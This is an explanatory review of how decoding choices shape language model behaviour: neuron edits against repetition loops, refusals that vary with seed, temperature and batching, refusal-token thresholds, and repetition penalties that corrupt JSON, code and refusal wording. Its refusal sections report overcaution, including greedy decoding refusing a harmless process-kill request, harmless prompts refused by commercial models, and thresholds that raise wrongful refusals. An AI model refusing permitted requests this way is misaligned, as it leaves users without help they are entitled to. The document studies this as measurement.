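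Lazaridis and colleagues tried edits in every layer from 8 to 20 and counted loops in full responses. Layer 10 was the only one where editing a few neurons reliably stopped the loops without hurting benchmark scores. Silencing the key neuron there changed the loop token's probability by less than 0.0001, so the single-token test had missed it. By their explanation, the neuron has a tiny effect at each step, and these effects add up over hundreds of tokens.

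The neuron's push may be larger than it appears. When a token's probability is 0.99997, lowering its logit by 1 relative to the alternatives reduces the probability by only about 0.00005. The same change would take a token from 50% to 27% if it had one equally likely alternative. A test inside an established loop can therefore miss a neuron that has a large effect while the model is still choosing between constellations. Measuring the neuron's effect at those earlier choices would help distinguish the two explanations.

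When the researchers silenced the three strongest loop-supporting neurons in layer 10, 4 of the 128 development responses still looped, on different constellations for different seeds, so other neurons could evidently sustain the same kind of failure. Reversing only the strongest of the three removed all the loops, perhaps because it steered the text away from the repeated answer instead of just removing one influence towards it.

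There was no sign of a common set of loop neurons in the 31B model either. Silencing only neurons that ranked highly for both *Firefly* and *The Wire*, two of the television series in the prompts, left at least 9 loops in 64 responses with thinking on. Silencing 1,000 neurons chosen for *Firefly* together with 100 chosen for *The Wire* left no loops.

### When a response stops looping but never finishes

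A response can avoid repetition and still not finish. With thinking on, the edited E2B ended 33 of 48 held-out responses by itself, down from 44 before the edit, so some of its apparent success at reducing loops came with fewer completed answers.

The problem was larger for the 26B and 31B models when Lazaridis and colleagues let them write 4,000 or 8,000 tokens on three difficult lists. The models often kept revisiting an uncertain fact, such as an episode title, and rephrasing their corrections without settling on an answer. The paper calls this "doom looping". Much of this looping isn't repetitive enough for the detector to count.

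| Model, 48 long responses each | Repeating at the limit | Self-correcting at the limit | Ended by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, original | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 31B, original | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |

The edits roughly halved the number of repeating responses, but fewer responses ended on their own. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the models lack the facts needed for their answers, and suppressing repetition can't supply them. They didn't establish this, but it is consistent with the failures continuing in another form.

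Training the network had a similar limit. On Qwen3.5-4B, another open model, the researchers compared an edit to 100 neurons with further training on preferred and rejected tokens at the points where loops began. They sampled at a temperature of 0.01, which is almost greedy. Using a detector built for that training method, they found loops in 181 of 400 responses from the original model, 104 after the edit and none after the training. But 113 of the 181 responses that originally looped still reached the token limit after training.

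### Repetition neurons and induction heads

Researchers had already changed looping by intervening on neurons. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) generated texts with four small models, starting each text with ten randomly sampled tokens and continuing with greedy decoding. They counted a text as repetitive if the same ten tokens appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. They then compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average over the 30 tokens after, and called the neurons with the largest increases "repetition neurons". These were most common in the last layer, with a smaller cluster in the middle layers.

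Hiraoka and Inui then took 100 new looping texts from each model and silenced these neurons from the point where the repetition had begun. This stopped the looping in up to 25% of the texts, or 35% with the best settings. Silencing random neurons stopped fewer loops. Increasing the neurons' activations in texts that had not looped produced more loops, though increasing those of random neurons also produced many. Hiraoka and Inui counted loops in whole greedy continuations, although Lazaridis and colleagues describe this earlier work as controlling the probabilities of repeated tokens. Their newer study differs mainly in making the edit permanent and testing it with sampling on held-out prompts.

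The signal to these neurons may come from induction heads, which are attention heads that copy earlier sequences. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head as one that promotes B after A if A was followed by B earlier in the text. If "The cat sat on the mat" has already appeared, a new "The cat" makes "sat" more likely. In a two-layer network made only of attention, an earlier head supplies information about each token's predecessor, and the induction head uses it to find what to copy. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on how networks work internally.

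Copying of this kind could sustain a loop, but its link to repetition neurons is only partial. Hiraoka and Inui found that repetition neurons and induction heads peaked in some of the same layers in one model but didn't line up well in two others. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested the relation by switching components off in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model ten labelled examples, such as "XHXH" for a repeating pattern, asked it to label a new sequence, and scored only the first token of its answer.

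Switching off the top 3% of induction heads reduced the share of patterned sequences labelled correctly by 53 to 77 percentage points, depending on the task. Switching off 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers reduced it by 38 to 68 points, and doing both reduced it by more than 90 points in three of five tasks. Doan and colleagues infer that the heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons that repeat it. The results would also fit two partly separate mechanisms that produce the same answer.

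In a separate test on 100 looping texts from greedy decoding, switching off induction heads reduced looping, but switching off random heads also reduced it to some extent. Switching off the late repetition neurons reduced looping by up to 40%, but those neurons also mattered for the labelling task, so removing them would damage a useful ability. Switching off repetition neurons in the middle layers reduced looping and lowered performance on patterned sequences by at most 7 points with ten examples.

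### Why a model may stop repeating a word

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) studies almost the opposite failure. When asked to repeat one word many times, some models eventually drift into unrelated text. The paper traces this to the attention sink, the tendency of later tokens to give unusually high attention to the first token. In Llama 2, the first attention layer marks the first token, and a neuron in the next layer then greatly enlarges that token's vector, which attracts attention in later layers.

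A long run of the same word disrupts this mechanism because attention takes a weighted average. Suppose a prompt has $k$ ordinary tokens followed by $n$ copies of "poem". As $n$ grows with $k$ fixed, the weight on the ordinary tokens shrinks roughly in proportion to $k/n$, so the average approaches the vector for "poem" alone. The network then can't distinguish the last "poem" from a single "poem" at the start of a text, and it treats the repeated words as attention sinks too. The number of repetitions needed ranged from about 450 in Llama 1 to 4,000 in Llama 3.

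The main measurements in this account cover vector sizes and attention on fixed inputs, so they include no sampled tokens or loop rate. Yona and colleagues also held the responsible neuron at its normal value and showed a few examples in which the model then kept repeating the requested word. They don't state the sampler for those examples or report how often the edit worked. Their work is good evidence about attention sinks, but it doesn't explain why Gemma fills a list with "Volans". In one of the unedited examples, the model stopped repeating "poem" and then fell into a loop about American industrialisation, so failing to repeat a requested word and getting stuck in a loop can occur in the same response.

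### What a successful edit proves

In the Gemma experiments, the original and edited models used the same prompts, sampler settings and seeds. If the selected edit reduces loops far more than random edits do, the chosen weights must affect looping. There is good evidence of this for E4B and for 31B with thinking on, so the network contributes to these loops, and a small change to it can prevent many of them.

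Reducing loops by editing neurons doesn't show that those neurons are the complete cause, or even that they started the loop. Reversing a neuron introduces an influence that the original network never had, which could stop a loop that began for other reasons. Silencing a neuron comes closer to removing a cause, but the results are also easy to misread. Hiraoka and Inui attribute roughly 30% of repetition to their neurons and ask what causes the other 70%, but the shares measured this way needn't add up to 100%. If either of two groups of neurons can sustain a loop alone, silencing only one changes nothing, so each group would appear to be responsible for 0%.

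Even when editing the network reduces looping, sampling may also affect whether the model loops. With the same weights and prompt, the unedited E2B looped on the constellations with seven seeds but not with the eighth.

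## Refusals that change with the seed and the temperature

The seed can also determine whether a model helps the user. Suppose someone asks how to kill a frozen computer process, a harmless request that contains an alarming word. The network gives the opening "I can't" a probability of 0.35 and divides the other 0.65 among three helpful openings. If each opening is a single token, the openings appear in the following shares of runs:

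| Opening | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't" | 100% | 46% | 35% | 30% |
| "Sure" | 0% | 24% | 25% | 25% |
| "To do this" | 0% | 18% | 22% | 24% |
| "First" | 0% | 12% | 18% | 21% |

With greedy decoding, the model always refuses, even though it assigns a 65% probability to helping. With sampling, it refuses in 35% of runs at temperature 1 and in about 46% at temperature 0.5, so a report that "the model refuses this question" would be wrong about most sampled runs.

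"I can't" ranks first only because the network has one likely way to refuse and three likely ways to help. If the network split the 0.35 evenly among "I can't", "I'm sorry" and "Unfortunately", each would get about 0.12, and greedy decoding would always pick a helpful opening. The easy action ranked first in Pipis and colleagues' path puzzle for the same reason.

The example assumes that the opening settles the answer, which is often roughly true. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) notes that refusals are worded so predictably that a few tokens are typically enough to recognise one. In reasoning models, however, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that the chain of thought influences whether the model refuses. For some prompts, different chains of thought lead to different outcomes, while rerunning the answer after a given chain nearly always gives the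 same outcome. Whether the model refuses is then determined over many tokens, and no single next-token distribution shows how likely a refusal is.

### How often the label changes

In *The Instability of Safety*, a preprint revised in October 2026, Larsen (2026) measured how often real refusals change. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and ran each request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Larsen turned off top-p and top-k, so only the temperature and the seed varied. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged whether each response refused, partly complied or complied.

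The table shows the percentage of prompts for which this label changed at least once.

| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1.0 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |

These percentages are easy to misread because one differing run out of 20 is enough to count a prompt as changing. If a model refuses a prompt 98% of the time, the chance of at least one different label is about 10% in five runs and 33% in twenty. How often a single run agrees with the majority is a more direct measure. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority label of the five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

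Many of the changes are also small. On average, labels changed for 24.9% of prompts, but for 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, so in more than half of the unstable cases the model moved only between refusing and partly complying.

Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By this definition, 89% of the 112 copyright prompts were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Larsen suggests that this reflects the model's uncertainty about whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. The labels may also be harder to apply, since a small model may write something that only resembles the requested song or passage.

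The category figures warrant some caution. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, and the unstable prompts about copyright, hacking and misinformation would add up to about 132, more than the total Larsen reports for any one model. Either some prompts fall into several categories or the figures were calculated on different bases.

The judge matters too. Larsen also had Llama 3.1 70B label the responses from two of the models, and the two judges agreed on 89.1% of them. Since both judges label most responses as refusals, they would agree about 71% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

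$$\kappa = \frac{0.891 - 0.712}{1 - 0.712} \approx 0.62.$$

A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.62 is well short of perfect agreement. Most of the disagreements concerned responses that Llama labeled refusals and Haiku labeled partial or full compliance. When Larsen kept only the responses on which the judges agreed, the share of prompts whose labels changed fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of that drop may come from removing real variation, because judges tend to disagree about borderline responses.

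### Why anything varies at temperature 0

The seed has no effect at temperature 0, so Larsen's five seeds at that setting only repeated the same run five times. Labels still changed between repeats for 5 to 12% of prompts.

The judge, Haiku, caused some of these changes. Larsen checked the prompts where all five greedy responses were byte-identical. Haiku gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B. So at least 9 of the 81 prompts with changing labels for Qwen 2.5 changed only because of the judge. Haiku ran at its default temperature of 1.0, so its own sampling probably made the tested model look less stable. If Haiku were equally inconsistent on all of Qwen 2.5's responses, it could account for around 50 of the 81 changes, but nobody has measured this.

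The wording of the responses also varied. Qwen 2.5 gave the same text all five times for only 17.6% of prompts, and Llama did so for 73.4%. The likely cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01.

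Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that batch size affects this order. According to the lab, the same batch of requests always gives the same result when a language model generates text, but the batch changes with the load on the server. The lab therefore rejects the common explanation that results vary because the parallel parts of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order.

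To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The lab then switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, these routines took 42 to 55 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same kind of routines to SGLang, another program for running models.

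Larger batches don't necessarily cause more variation. In an illustration from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a greedy response from Qwen3-8B changed at token 58 in a batch of 8 identical prompts, but not in batches of 32 or 128.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which rounding reversed a near tie. In one run, the network gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same preceding text, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead. The gap between the two logits had changed by about 0.12. In the example at the start of this section, "I can't" leads "Sure" by 0.34, so a change of that size wouldn't alter the refusal.

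The disturbance arises in the network's computation, but greedy decoding magnifies it. The probability of "know" fell by about 3 percentage points, so sampling at temperature 1 would choose it less often by the same amount, whereas greedy decoding went from always choosing it to never choosing it. Yuan and colleagues found that doing the arithmetic with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers removed nearly all of the variation between greedy runs.

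Rounding should affect refusals that begin in the first few words less than it affects later text. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that batch size has little effect on the network's internal values at the prompt positions, and the first word of the answer depends only on those values. Rounding affects a refusal that the model is very likely to give even less, because numerical variation is negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026).

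In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested refusals directly by running the same prompts under different batch conditions at temperature 0. In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, an automatic scorer found changes in 0.51% of safety labels. But when Kadadekar read 63 of the candidate cases, only 17 were real changes in behaviour. Most of the rest were rewordings that the scorer had mislabelled. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, based on one reviewer's judgement.

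Kadadekar also reran 55 suspected cases. Under vLLM's standard routines, 22 changed label again, while none did under routines that don't depend on batch size. This is good evidence that batching caused those changes, but the cases were selected for being unstable, so they can't show how common the problem is.

A rate of 0.16% is far below Larsen's 5 to 12%. The two studies differ in their models, prompts and definitions, but judge noise, a third label for partial compliance and five repeats all raise Larsen's figure. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 1.0 to 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed across repeated greedy runs, even though only 12 to 58% of the responses were identical. Most differences in wording therefore left the verdict unchanged.

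Repeatable output doesn't show how close a system came to answering differently. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that deterministic tests hide rare but important outcomes, and that researchers should want the same distribution of answers across runs rather than the same answer. In the opening example, greedy decoding would produce a refusal every time, and those refusals wouldn't show that most of the probability lay on helping.

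### Larger models

Larsen's results cover only small models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a related test on larger ones. The test took harmless prompts that a model had refused once and repeated each one four times. The table shows how many of these prompts the model refused at least once and answered at least once.

| Model | Refused and answered | Share |
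|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 of 297 | 10.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 144 of 1,311 | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 462 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 75 of 833 | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 105 of 702 | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37 of 336 | 11.0% |

Refusals can evidently change from run to run in large commercial models too, but this test doesn't replicate Larsen's study. Its prompts were harmless, and each had already produced a refusal. It also compares repeated requests to a service, so it doesn't separate the effect of sampling from anything else that may differ between requests.

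Temperature 0 doesn't remove the variation in commercial services either. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a study of how models respond to pseudo-science, GPT-5.1 Chat refused to score the same prompt in 6 of 20 runs in one round of testing and 3 of 20 in another, all at temperature 0. Rounding could cause this if refusing and answering were nearly tied, but an outsider can't check without access to the logits and the server. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs through its website and in none through the API, where it gave the same score every time. The seed is unlikely to explain such a consistent difference.

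### Most refusals survive every setting

For 72 to 82% of prompts in Larsen's study, depending on the model, Haiku gave the responses from all 20 runs the same label, regardless of temperature or seed. The models refused most of these prompts every time. Across all prompts, 79 to 93% of responses were refusals.

The sampler can't easily explain this. If the network gave refusal a total probability of 0.8 at each positive temperature, the chance of 15 refusals in 15 sampled runs would be 3.5%. Consistent refusals across hundreds of prompts therefore suggest that the network puts nearly all its probability on refusing them, as one would expect if training had produced a general disposition to refuse. They don't rule out rare exceptions, since a model that refuses 95% of the time would still have a 46% chance of refusing 15 times in a row.

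Research on the internals of open chat models, some of it cited by Kadadekar, also ties refusal to patterns in their activations. Howard and colleagues found that decoding settings can weaken refusals. Even at a temperature of 2.0, though, seven models with up to 27 billion parameters kept an average of 91.9% of the refusals they gave under greedy decoding.

Training also determines which prompts are close calls. In the opening example, the network gives "I can't" a probability of 0.35, and the seed only determines which opening appears in a given run. A network can easily be disposed to refuse clearly harmful requests and still respond inconsistently to borderline ones.

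### Refusal tokens with an adjustable threshold

Apart from penalties that reword refusals and scorers that favour them, an operator can build the decision to refuse into the sampler. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained models to begin every response with one of two special tokens, one meaning "refuse" and the other "respond". The probability of the refusal token then measures how strongly the network leans towards refusing, and the operator chooses a threshold $\tau$. The program writes the refusal token whenever

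$$p(\text{refuse}) > \tau.$$

Suppose a network gives the refusal token a probability of 0.35 and the response token 0.65 for some prompt. Whether it refuses then depends only on the decoding rule. All ways of refusing share one token and all ways of helping share the other, so greedy decoding picks the more likely behavior, and the model helps every time. Plain sampling produces a refusal in 35% of runs. If the system instead refuses whenever the refusal token's probability exceeds a threshold, it always refuses at a threshold of 0.1 and never at 0.5.

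Jain and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with 1,000 questions that the model should refuse and 379 that it should answer. Some of the questions it should refuse raised no safety concern, such as those that asked for information the model couldn't have or treated it as a person. A threshold of 0.1 raised the refusal rate for requests the model couldn't support from 90% to 95%, but it also raised wrongful refusals from 13% to 23%. When they used separate tokens for different kinds of refusal and lowered the threshold for only two kinds, wrongful refusals stayed at about 12%.

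In their results, the first token usually but not always indicated whether the model would refuse. After a refusal token, the judge labelled 1,019 of 1,048 responses (97%) as refusals. After a response token, it labelled 277 of 323 (86%) as answers. Many of the 29 answers that followed a refusal token began with a disclaimer, such as that an AI has no personal opinions, and then answered the question.

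The special tokens made the models somewhat more consistent. Over five sampled runs, the model trained with the tokens gave the same type of response to 87% of the questions, compared with 81% for a model trained without them. Neither model used a threshold in the test, so this improvement came from training. A threshold would remove all variation in the first token, leaving only the variation that comes after it.

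### Empty and truncated answers

A model can also appear to refuse when it has only failed to produce an answer. In machine translation, an empty output can be the most probable one even though the network has no tendency to refuse. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) developed an exact search that always finds a network's most probable complete translation, and applied it to an English-to-German network on 2,169 sentences. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was an empty string.

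Short outputs have an advantage because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole translation. Suppose the end token has a probability of 0.01 at the first step, while a good 20-token translation has a probability of 0.75 at each step. The good translation then has a probability of $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.003, so the empty translation is about three times as probable. Greedy decoding would still choose the good translation, since its first token is far more probable than the end token.

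In Stahlberg and Byrne's study, greedy decoding and beam search never produced an empty translation, because both failed to find the network's most probable output. When they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, exact search still tended to return translations that were too short. They concluded that the network had a general bias towards short outputs, which ordinary decoding methods had hidden. A later paper, *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021), also describes the empty string as commonly having the highest probability.

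These translation networks show that an empty output need not reflect any judgement about the request, though they don't show that today's chat models prefer empty answers. In a chat system, an empty output may also result from a server error, or from a reasoning model reaching its token limit before it starts to answer. A scorer that counts everything except a useful answer as a refusal would include all of these.

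Truncation can also make a helpful response look like a refusal. If a response begins with a disclaimer and then helps, cutting it off early may leave only the disclaimer. Larsen limited responses to 512 tokens and doesn't report how many reached that limit. This matters most for Qwen 3 8B, which had the highest refusal rate, at 92.5%. If its thinking mode was on, some responses may have ended before the answer began.

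In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well language models simulate environments, the researchers sent the same request again when a model returned an empty response or an error, and counted refusals separately. They found 3,696 refusals, all from four Claude models. For 99.4% of these, the provider said the request had triggered restrictions on cyber content.

How a benchmark counts refusals can change its results considerably. Claude Opus 5 refused 64% of the items in *GlobeBench* and passed 44% of the rest. Counting every refusal as a failure gives it a score of about 16%, which reflects where the provider's restrictions apply more than how well the network can simulate an environment.

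## Repetition penalties that break JSON and reword refusals

JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, constantly reuses a few punctuation marks. Every field name needs quotation marks, fields need commas between them, and every opening brace needs a closing one. A repetition penalty makes these marks less likely after their first use, so it can break JSON that the model would otherwise have written correctly. It can also lead the model to misspell code or word its refusals oddly.

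The most common repetition penalty comes from *CTRL* (2019), a paper about a language model of the same name. A well-trained model asked for the capital of Australia ranks Canberra first but gives some probability to Sydney and Melbourne, so sampling sometimes produces a wrong answer. Greedy decoding avoids that but tends to repeat the same text. As a compromise, *CTRL* proposed decoding greedily and dividing the logit of every token already generated by a number $\theta$ of about 1.2.

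Dividing lowers a positive logit but raises a negative one. With $\theta = 1.3$, for example, −2 becomes about −1.5, so the penalty makes that token more likely. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, an independent preprint, traces the accepted fix to a bug report that Hugging Face received in 2019 about its software library for running models. The fix multiplies negative logits instead, so the usual formula for a token that has already appeared is now

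$$z' = \begin{cases} z/\theta & \text{if } z \ge 0,\\ z\,\theta & \text{if } z < 0.\end{cases}$$

Setting $\theta$ to 1 turns the penalty off. At any other value, a token that has appeared fifty times gets the same penalty as one that has appeared once.

Presence and frequency penalties subtract from the logit instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula that OpenAI's API uses, which for a token that has appeared $n \ge 1$ times is

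$$z' = z - \alpha n - \beta.$$

Here $\beta$ is the presence penalty, which is the same however often the token has appeared, and $\alpha$ is the frequency penalty, which grows with every use.

### Why the same setting differs between models

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the next-token distribution unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Training adjusts the network only through its probabilities, so it doesn't determine where zero falls among the logits, even though the multiplicative penalty depends on this.

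Suppose two tokens have logits 4 and 3.2, and only the first has appeared before. A repetition penalty with $\theta = 1.3$ lowers the first logit to 3.08, below the second. Subtracting 5 from both original logits gives −1 and −1.8 without changing the probabilities, but the same penalty then lowers the first logit only to −1.3, which is still above the second. A presence penalty of 1 would put the first token 0.2 behind the second in both versions.

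The multiplicative penalty lowers a positive logit by $z(1 - 1/\theta)$ and a negative one by $|z|(\theta - 1)$. Its strength therefore depends on the logit's distance from zero, and a token whose logit is exactly zero gets no penalty.

Hollows measured the effect in five models with up to 7 billion parameters by running two equivalent versions of each, one with 5 added to every logit and one with 5 subtracted. Each version used greedy decoding to continue 200 Wikipedia article openings by 200 tokens. Without a penalty, the two versions agreed at all 40,000 positions. With a repetition penalty of $\theta = 1.3$, they differed at 58% of positions in GPT-2 and at 92 to 96% in the other four models. With a presence penalty of 1, they never differed.

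These percentages greatly overstate how often the shift itself changes a choice, because once two texts differ at one token, about 99% of their later tokens differ too. A single changed choice at token 10 of 200 makes about 95% of the text different. In four of the models, the median first difference came between tokens 4 and 10. The number of texts in which the shift changed at least one choice is more informative. It was all 200 for those four models and 180 for GPT-2.

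Real models have different zero points, so a value of $\theta$ that works well for one can be much too strong for another. The median top logit was about 13 in GPT-2 large and 25 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so $\theta = 1.3$ would lower a typical top token's logit by 3.1 in the first and 5.7 in the second. The penalty's strength can also vary from step to step within a model. GPT-2 is an extreme case, with top logits that ranged from roughly −230 to +150 depending on the position.

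### When a penalty changes the top token

Suppose the top token has a positive logit $z$ and has appeared before, while the runner-up has not and is behind by a gap $g$. After the penalty, the top token has $z/\theta$ and the runner-up still has $z - g$. Greedy decoding switches to the runner-up when $z/\theta < z - g$, or

$$g < z\left(1 - \frac{1}{\theta}\right).$$

With $z = 20$, the right-hand side is 4.6 for $\theta = 1.3$ and 1.8 for $\theta = 1.1$. A gap of $g$ makes the top token $e^g$ times as probable as the runner-up, so at $\theta = 1.3$ greedy decoding can choose a runner-up that was up to about 100 times less probable before the penalty. It could, for example, choose a token with a 1% probability over one with 99%. At $\theta = 1.1$, the runner-up can be at most about 6 times less probable.

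Hollows checked this condition on 164 programming tasks with StarCoder2-7B, an open model for writing code. The condition predicted almost perfectly which greedy choices the penalty would change, as expected, since it follows from arithmetic. Across settings from 1.1 to 1.5, the penalty changed 27,720 of the 48,919 choices to which the condition applied, or 57%.

### Valid JSON falls from 97% to 23%

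A repetition penalty can favor wrong tokens in JSON because the correct comma or closing brace has usually appeared before, while the wrong alternatives often haven't. Hollows had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write JSON objects for 200 real schemas, which specify what fields an object must have and what each may contain. Without a penalty, 97% of the objects were valid and matched their schema, but this fell to 95.5% at $\theta = 1.1$ and 23% at 1.3. Most of the objects that were still valid at 1.3 came from nearly empty schemas with no required fields, which left little punctuation for the penalty to disrupt.

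Other programs gave similar results at 1.3, with 24% valid in vLLM and 29% in llama.cpp. The share fell to 12% under llama.cpp's default setting, which penalises only tokens that appeared among the last 64. Hollows attributes this drop to the short window, which concentrates the penalty on recently used punctuation that the format requires and spares wrong alternatives that last appeared further back.

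The loss at 1.1 was small, but it can be larger for other structured text. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the same Qwen model solved 59% without a penalty and 47% at 1.1.

A mild penalty can also make JSON more reliable. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) ran Qwen3-4B 15 times on each of three JSON prompts, using its developers' recommended sampler settings. Of the 45 outputs, 12 were valid JSON without a penalty and 23 were valid with a penalty of 1.1 over the last 4,096 tokens. The penalty probably helped by reducing loops. Across a wider set of 360 structured outputs, including tables and lists, the number that looped until the length limit fell from 59 to 22. Three prompts are too few to estimate the usual benefit, but the result fits the idea that a penalty helps when loops spoil more outputs than missing punctuation does.

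A mild penalty may nevertheless be too weak to end a loop that has already taken hold. Chen and Wang worked out when this happens if the sampler applies top-p at 0.9 after the penalty. Suppose the next repeated token has probability $q$ and the penalty takes at most $D$ off its logit. Top-p still removes every other token if

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - D \ge \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}.$$

With $D = 2$, this holds whenever $q$ is at least 0.985, which loops often exceed. Chen and Wang fed eleven models passages repeated up to 200 times and calculated whether the sampler left any way out of the loop. With a penalty of 1.1 over the last 64 tokens, in ten of the models, between 31% and 99% of the passages still had no way out during the last ten repetitions. A stronger multiplicative penalty gave most of them a way out, but the JSON results show the damage such a penalty can do.

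### Invented code and reworded refusals

In their study of editing Gemma 4's neurons, Lazaridis and colleagues also tested how a repetition penalty affects code. They asked two unedited Gemma models for a long Rust program, using 30 seeds at temperature 0.7. The table shows how many responses passed their check, which also accepted sound programs that hit the length limit.

| Model | $\theta = 1.00$ | $\theta = 1.15$ | $\theta = 1.30$ |
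|---|---|---|---|
| E4B | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| 31B | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

At a repetition penalty of 1.30, 22 of E4B's responses reached the 4,096-token limit, and at least 20 of those contained invented names or invalid syntax. One used the nonexistent "writable!" in place of "writeln!", a standard Rust command for writing a line of text. The penalty also changed the wording of refusals, turning "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus" or "I cannot assist with such".

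This could happen when the flip condition is met. Suppose "that" has a logit of 20 and "thus" has 16, which makes "that" about 55 times as probable. If "that" has already appeared in the conversation and "thus" hasn't, a penalty of 1.3 lowers the logit of "that" to 15.4, so "thus" becomes more probable. Lazaridis and colleagues propose the same mechanism for the Rust errors, but they didn't measure the logits.

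In the example, the network gives the correct word a much higher probability before the repetition penalty is applied, and the decision to refuse is intact. Someone who saw only "writable!" might conclude that Gemma had never properly learned Rust, and a safety researcher might take "I cannot help with thus" as evidence that further training or an attack had damaged the part of the network responsible for refusals. An automatic scorer that looks for the standard refusal sentence could count the reworded refusal as an answer.

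Rerunning the same prompts with $\theta = 1$, which turns the penalty off, exposes these errors. E4B then passed the Rust check with all 30 seeds, so it can write the program. Likewise, the Qwen model can follow a schema, since its JSON score was 97% without a penalty and 23% with one. The evidence on refusals is weaker, because Lazaridis and colleagues give only examples and don't report how often the wording changed.

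The damage from a penalty still depends on the model, since 31B made no such errors at 1.30. Lazaridis and colleagues suspect that the larger model favors correct code more strongly over the alternatives. They used only one Rust prompt, so E4B's clean results at 1.15 may not hold for other programs. A penalty of 1.15 helped on long factual lists, where the unedited 26B model finished 29 of 48 responses by itself, compared with 14 without the penalty.

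### Penalising log-probabilities instead of logits

Hollows proposes converting the logits to log-probabilities before applying the penalty. This removes the dependence on the zero point, because log-probabilities don't change when every logit shifts by the same amount. Log-probabilities are also never positive, so the formula always multiplies them by $\theta$. This turns a seen token's probability $p$ into $p^\theta$ before the sampler rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

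With this change, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B produced valid JSON 97% of the time at $\theta = 1.3$. But the same $\theta$ now gives a much weaker penalty. A token with a probability of 0.9 has a log-probability of −0.105, and multiplying that by 1.3 lowers it by only 0.03, whereas the original penalty would lower a logit of 20 by 4.6.

For a fairer comparison, Hollows looked for the setting at which the new penalty reduced repetition as much as the old one. To match the old penalty at 1.1, the new one had to be set to 2.51 in Pythia-2.8B and 6.63 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. In six of seven models, no setting up to 10 matched the old penalty at 1.3.

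The new penalty is limited because it hardly affects tokens that are nearly certain. For an unseen runner-up to win under greedy decoding, $\theta$ must exceed $\ln p_{\text{runner-up}} / \ln p_{\text{top}}$. This threshold is 1.7 if the runner-up has probability 0.3 and the top token 0.5, but 458 if they have 0.01 and 0.99. An established loop often pushes the next token's probability close to 1, so the penalty has the least effect when the loop is strongest.

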